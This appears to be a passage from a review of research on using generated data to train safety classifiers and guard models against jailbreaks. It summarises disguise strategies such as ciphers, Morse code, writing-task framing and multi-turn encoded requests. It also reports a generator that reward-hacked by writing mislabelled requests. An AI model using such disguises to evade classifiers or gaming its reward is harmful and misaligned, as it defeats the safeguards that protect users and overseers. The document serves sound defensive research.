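In later tests, attackers could make requests and answers look harmless to a classifier that read each separately. In Constitutional Classifiers++, released in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a classifier that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks on it, nobody found a method that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

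Cunningham and colleagues attribute this improvement to the use of context, the two-stage screening and probes of the chat model's internal activations. They generated their training data in the same general way as before, so the improvement is not evidence that more augmentation helps. Context should help against paraphrase in particular, because an answer about defeating a deadbolt reveals the purpose of the question about the couple next door.

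The evidence that context alone helps is weaker than the headline result suggests. In an intermediate test, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design, and two in 226,000 queries to a design that used context. At the older design's rate, we would expect about four in 226,000 queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five.

### Many variants of one attack

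A developer can also wait for an attack to appear and then train on variants of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak. They gave Llama 3.1 70B one successful example of each kind and asked it to summarise the strategy, then apply it to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the results together with an equal number of harmless prompts.

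They tested the guard model on new attacks of the same kinds and on variants that differed from the training examples. Three of the six kinds illustrate the difference:

| Strategy | Familiar form | Unfamiliar variant |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the request | Caesar cipher or character codes | Morse code |
| Hiding the request in a writing task | Completing a table or a computer program | Completing a paragraph |
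| Leading up to it over several messages | Ordinary text | Encoded text |

After the defence was given one example of each attack strategy, attacks in the familiar form succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unfamiliar variants succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Four other defences, including filters based on text patterns, did worse on the unfamiliar variants.

As a control, Peng and colleagues repeated the original examples, without generated variants, until the training set was equally large. The average success rate across familiar and unfamiliar attacks was 12% in this run, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. They also adjusted the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before training. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from extra training or a lower threshold. This is the best evidence so far that text written by a language model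 can make a guard model harder to evade.

However, these variants are not paraphrases, because they put different harmful requests into the same disguise instead of rewording the same request. The guard may have learned to recognise six disguises without getting better at recognising harmful intent in new words. The stable refusal rate on harmless prompts does not rule this out, because those prompts came from WildChat, where few people put innocent questions into a cipher or a jailbreak template. Harmless requests in the same disguises would have tested for this.

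Some of the variants also had wrong labels. In one case, the model was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build an emergency warning device from household materials. Peng and colleagues report many unfaithful variants. Their training sets contained about 1,000 attacks per strategy, so they seem to have discarded few of these variants, if any. The guard improved anyway, perhaps because the disguise was enough to identify most attacks.

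Peng and colleagues generated the test attacks in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained guard. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks that evade it.

### Checking the rewritten text

Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) developed *GRAID* at the bank Capital One for companies that have only a few examples of the requests they want to block. The method first uses a fine-tuned Llama model to generate new texts that stay close to the originals. Another model, Mixtral, then rewrites all of them. It may change the tone or length, replace words with synonyms, or add irrelevant details, meaningless strings or grammatical mistakes. *GRAID* checks each rewritten text before adding it to the training data.

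Each rewrite must differ enough from the original, still deserve its label, and follow at least one of the permitted kinds of change. Mixtral itself checks the last two requirements. If a rewrite fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to five rounds.

Rad and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, on data from BeaverTails and WildGuard. The table gives the average F1 score across categories. The training sets for the last two columns are the same size, but for the last one the researchers used Mixtral's first attempts without checking them.

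| Classifier and dataset | Originals only | With texts from the first stage | With checked rewritings too | With unchecked rewritings too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Checking the rewritings raised the score by one to five points. In three of the four cases, adding unchecked rewritings did not improve on the first stage alone, and in one of those it lowered the score by four points. The checks covered variety as well as labels, so false labels may not be the only reason the unchecked rewritings did worse.

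The classifiers seem to have sorted problematic texts by type, with no harmless class. The four categories are illegal activities, violence, insulting language and controversial topics, and in most rows the overall F1 is the average of those four. These scores therefore do not measure how well the classifiers separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They also do not measure resistance to rewording, because the test texts were ordinary ones from the two datasets.

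### Small classifiers and a generator that cheated

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple worked on a classifier with only 300 million parameters. They had language models write a million extra requests, half harmful and half harmless, and used models without the usual safety training for the harmful half. About 200,000 were paraphrases of existing requests, and the rest were new.

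| Added requests | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPRC | WildGuard F1 | WildGuard AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.442 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| 100,000 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 0.776 | 0.862 |
| 200,000 | 0.581 | 0.644 | 0.813 | 0.894 |
| 500,000 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.796 | 0.875 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.554 | 0.565 | 0.855 | 0.890 |

The added requests helped on ToxicChat, but the first 100,000 helped more than the full million. On WildGuard, they always lowered AUPRC, even when F1 rose. EDA had the reverse effect on average in the HarmAug comparison.

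Filtering the generated data worked better than adding more of it. When Ilin and colleagues kept only generated requests that resembled real ones, F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Unlike *GRAID*, which discards rewritings too similar to their originals, this filter discards texts too different from real requests. It suits a test made up of typical requests, but would tend to remove the unusual wording that someone might use to evade a classifier.

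To generate harder examples, Ilin and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model on requests that were difficult for the classifier, used it to write 10,000 more, and retrained the classifier on them. On ToxicChat, AUPRC rose from 0.737 to 0.783, but F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.572.

Next, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator according to the classifier's loss on each text it wrote. The first round brought no further gain, and the second lowered AUPRC to 0.694 and F1 to 0.470. They read the generated texts and found that the generator had learned to write unsafe requests when asked for safe ones, and safe requests when asked for unsafe ones.

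Rewarding the generator for the classifier's loss encouraged it to write mislabelled requests. Suppose the generator is told to write a harmless request, so the label is "safe". If it writes a harmless but confusing request that the classifier gives a 50% chance of being safe, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If it writes a plainly harmful request, the classifier correctly gives it a 1% chance of being safe, and the loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The generator gets almost seven times as much reward for a mislabelled example as for a difficult one, and retraining on the mislabelled example then penalises the classifier for its correct prediction.

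Any search for text that a classifier gets wrong will also find text with the wrong label. The generator should therefore receive a reward only when a separate judge, or a person, confirms the label. Ilin and colleagues used panels of language models to check labels elsewhere in their work, but the reward in this experiment depended only on the classifier's loss. They did not test the finished classifier on held-out paraphrases, so whether adversarial training made it harder to evade by rewording a request is unclear.
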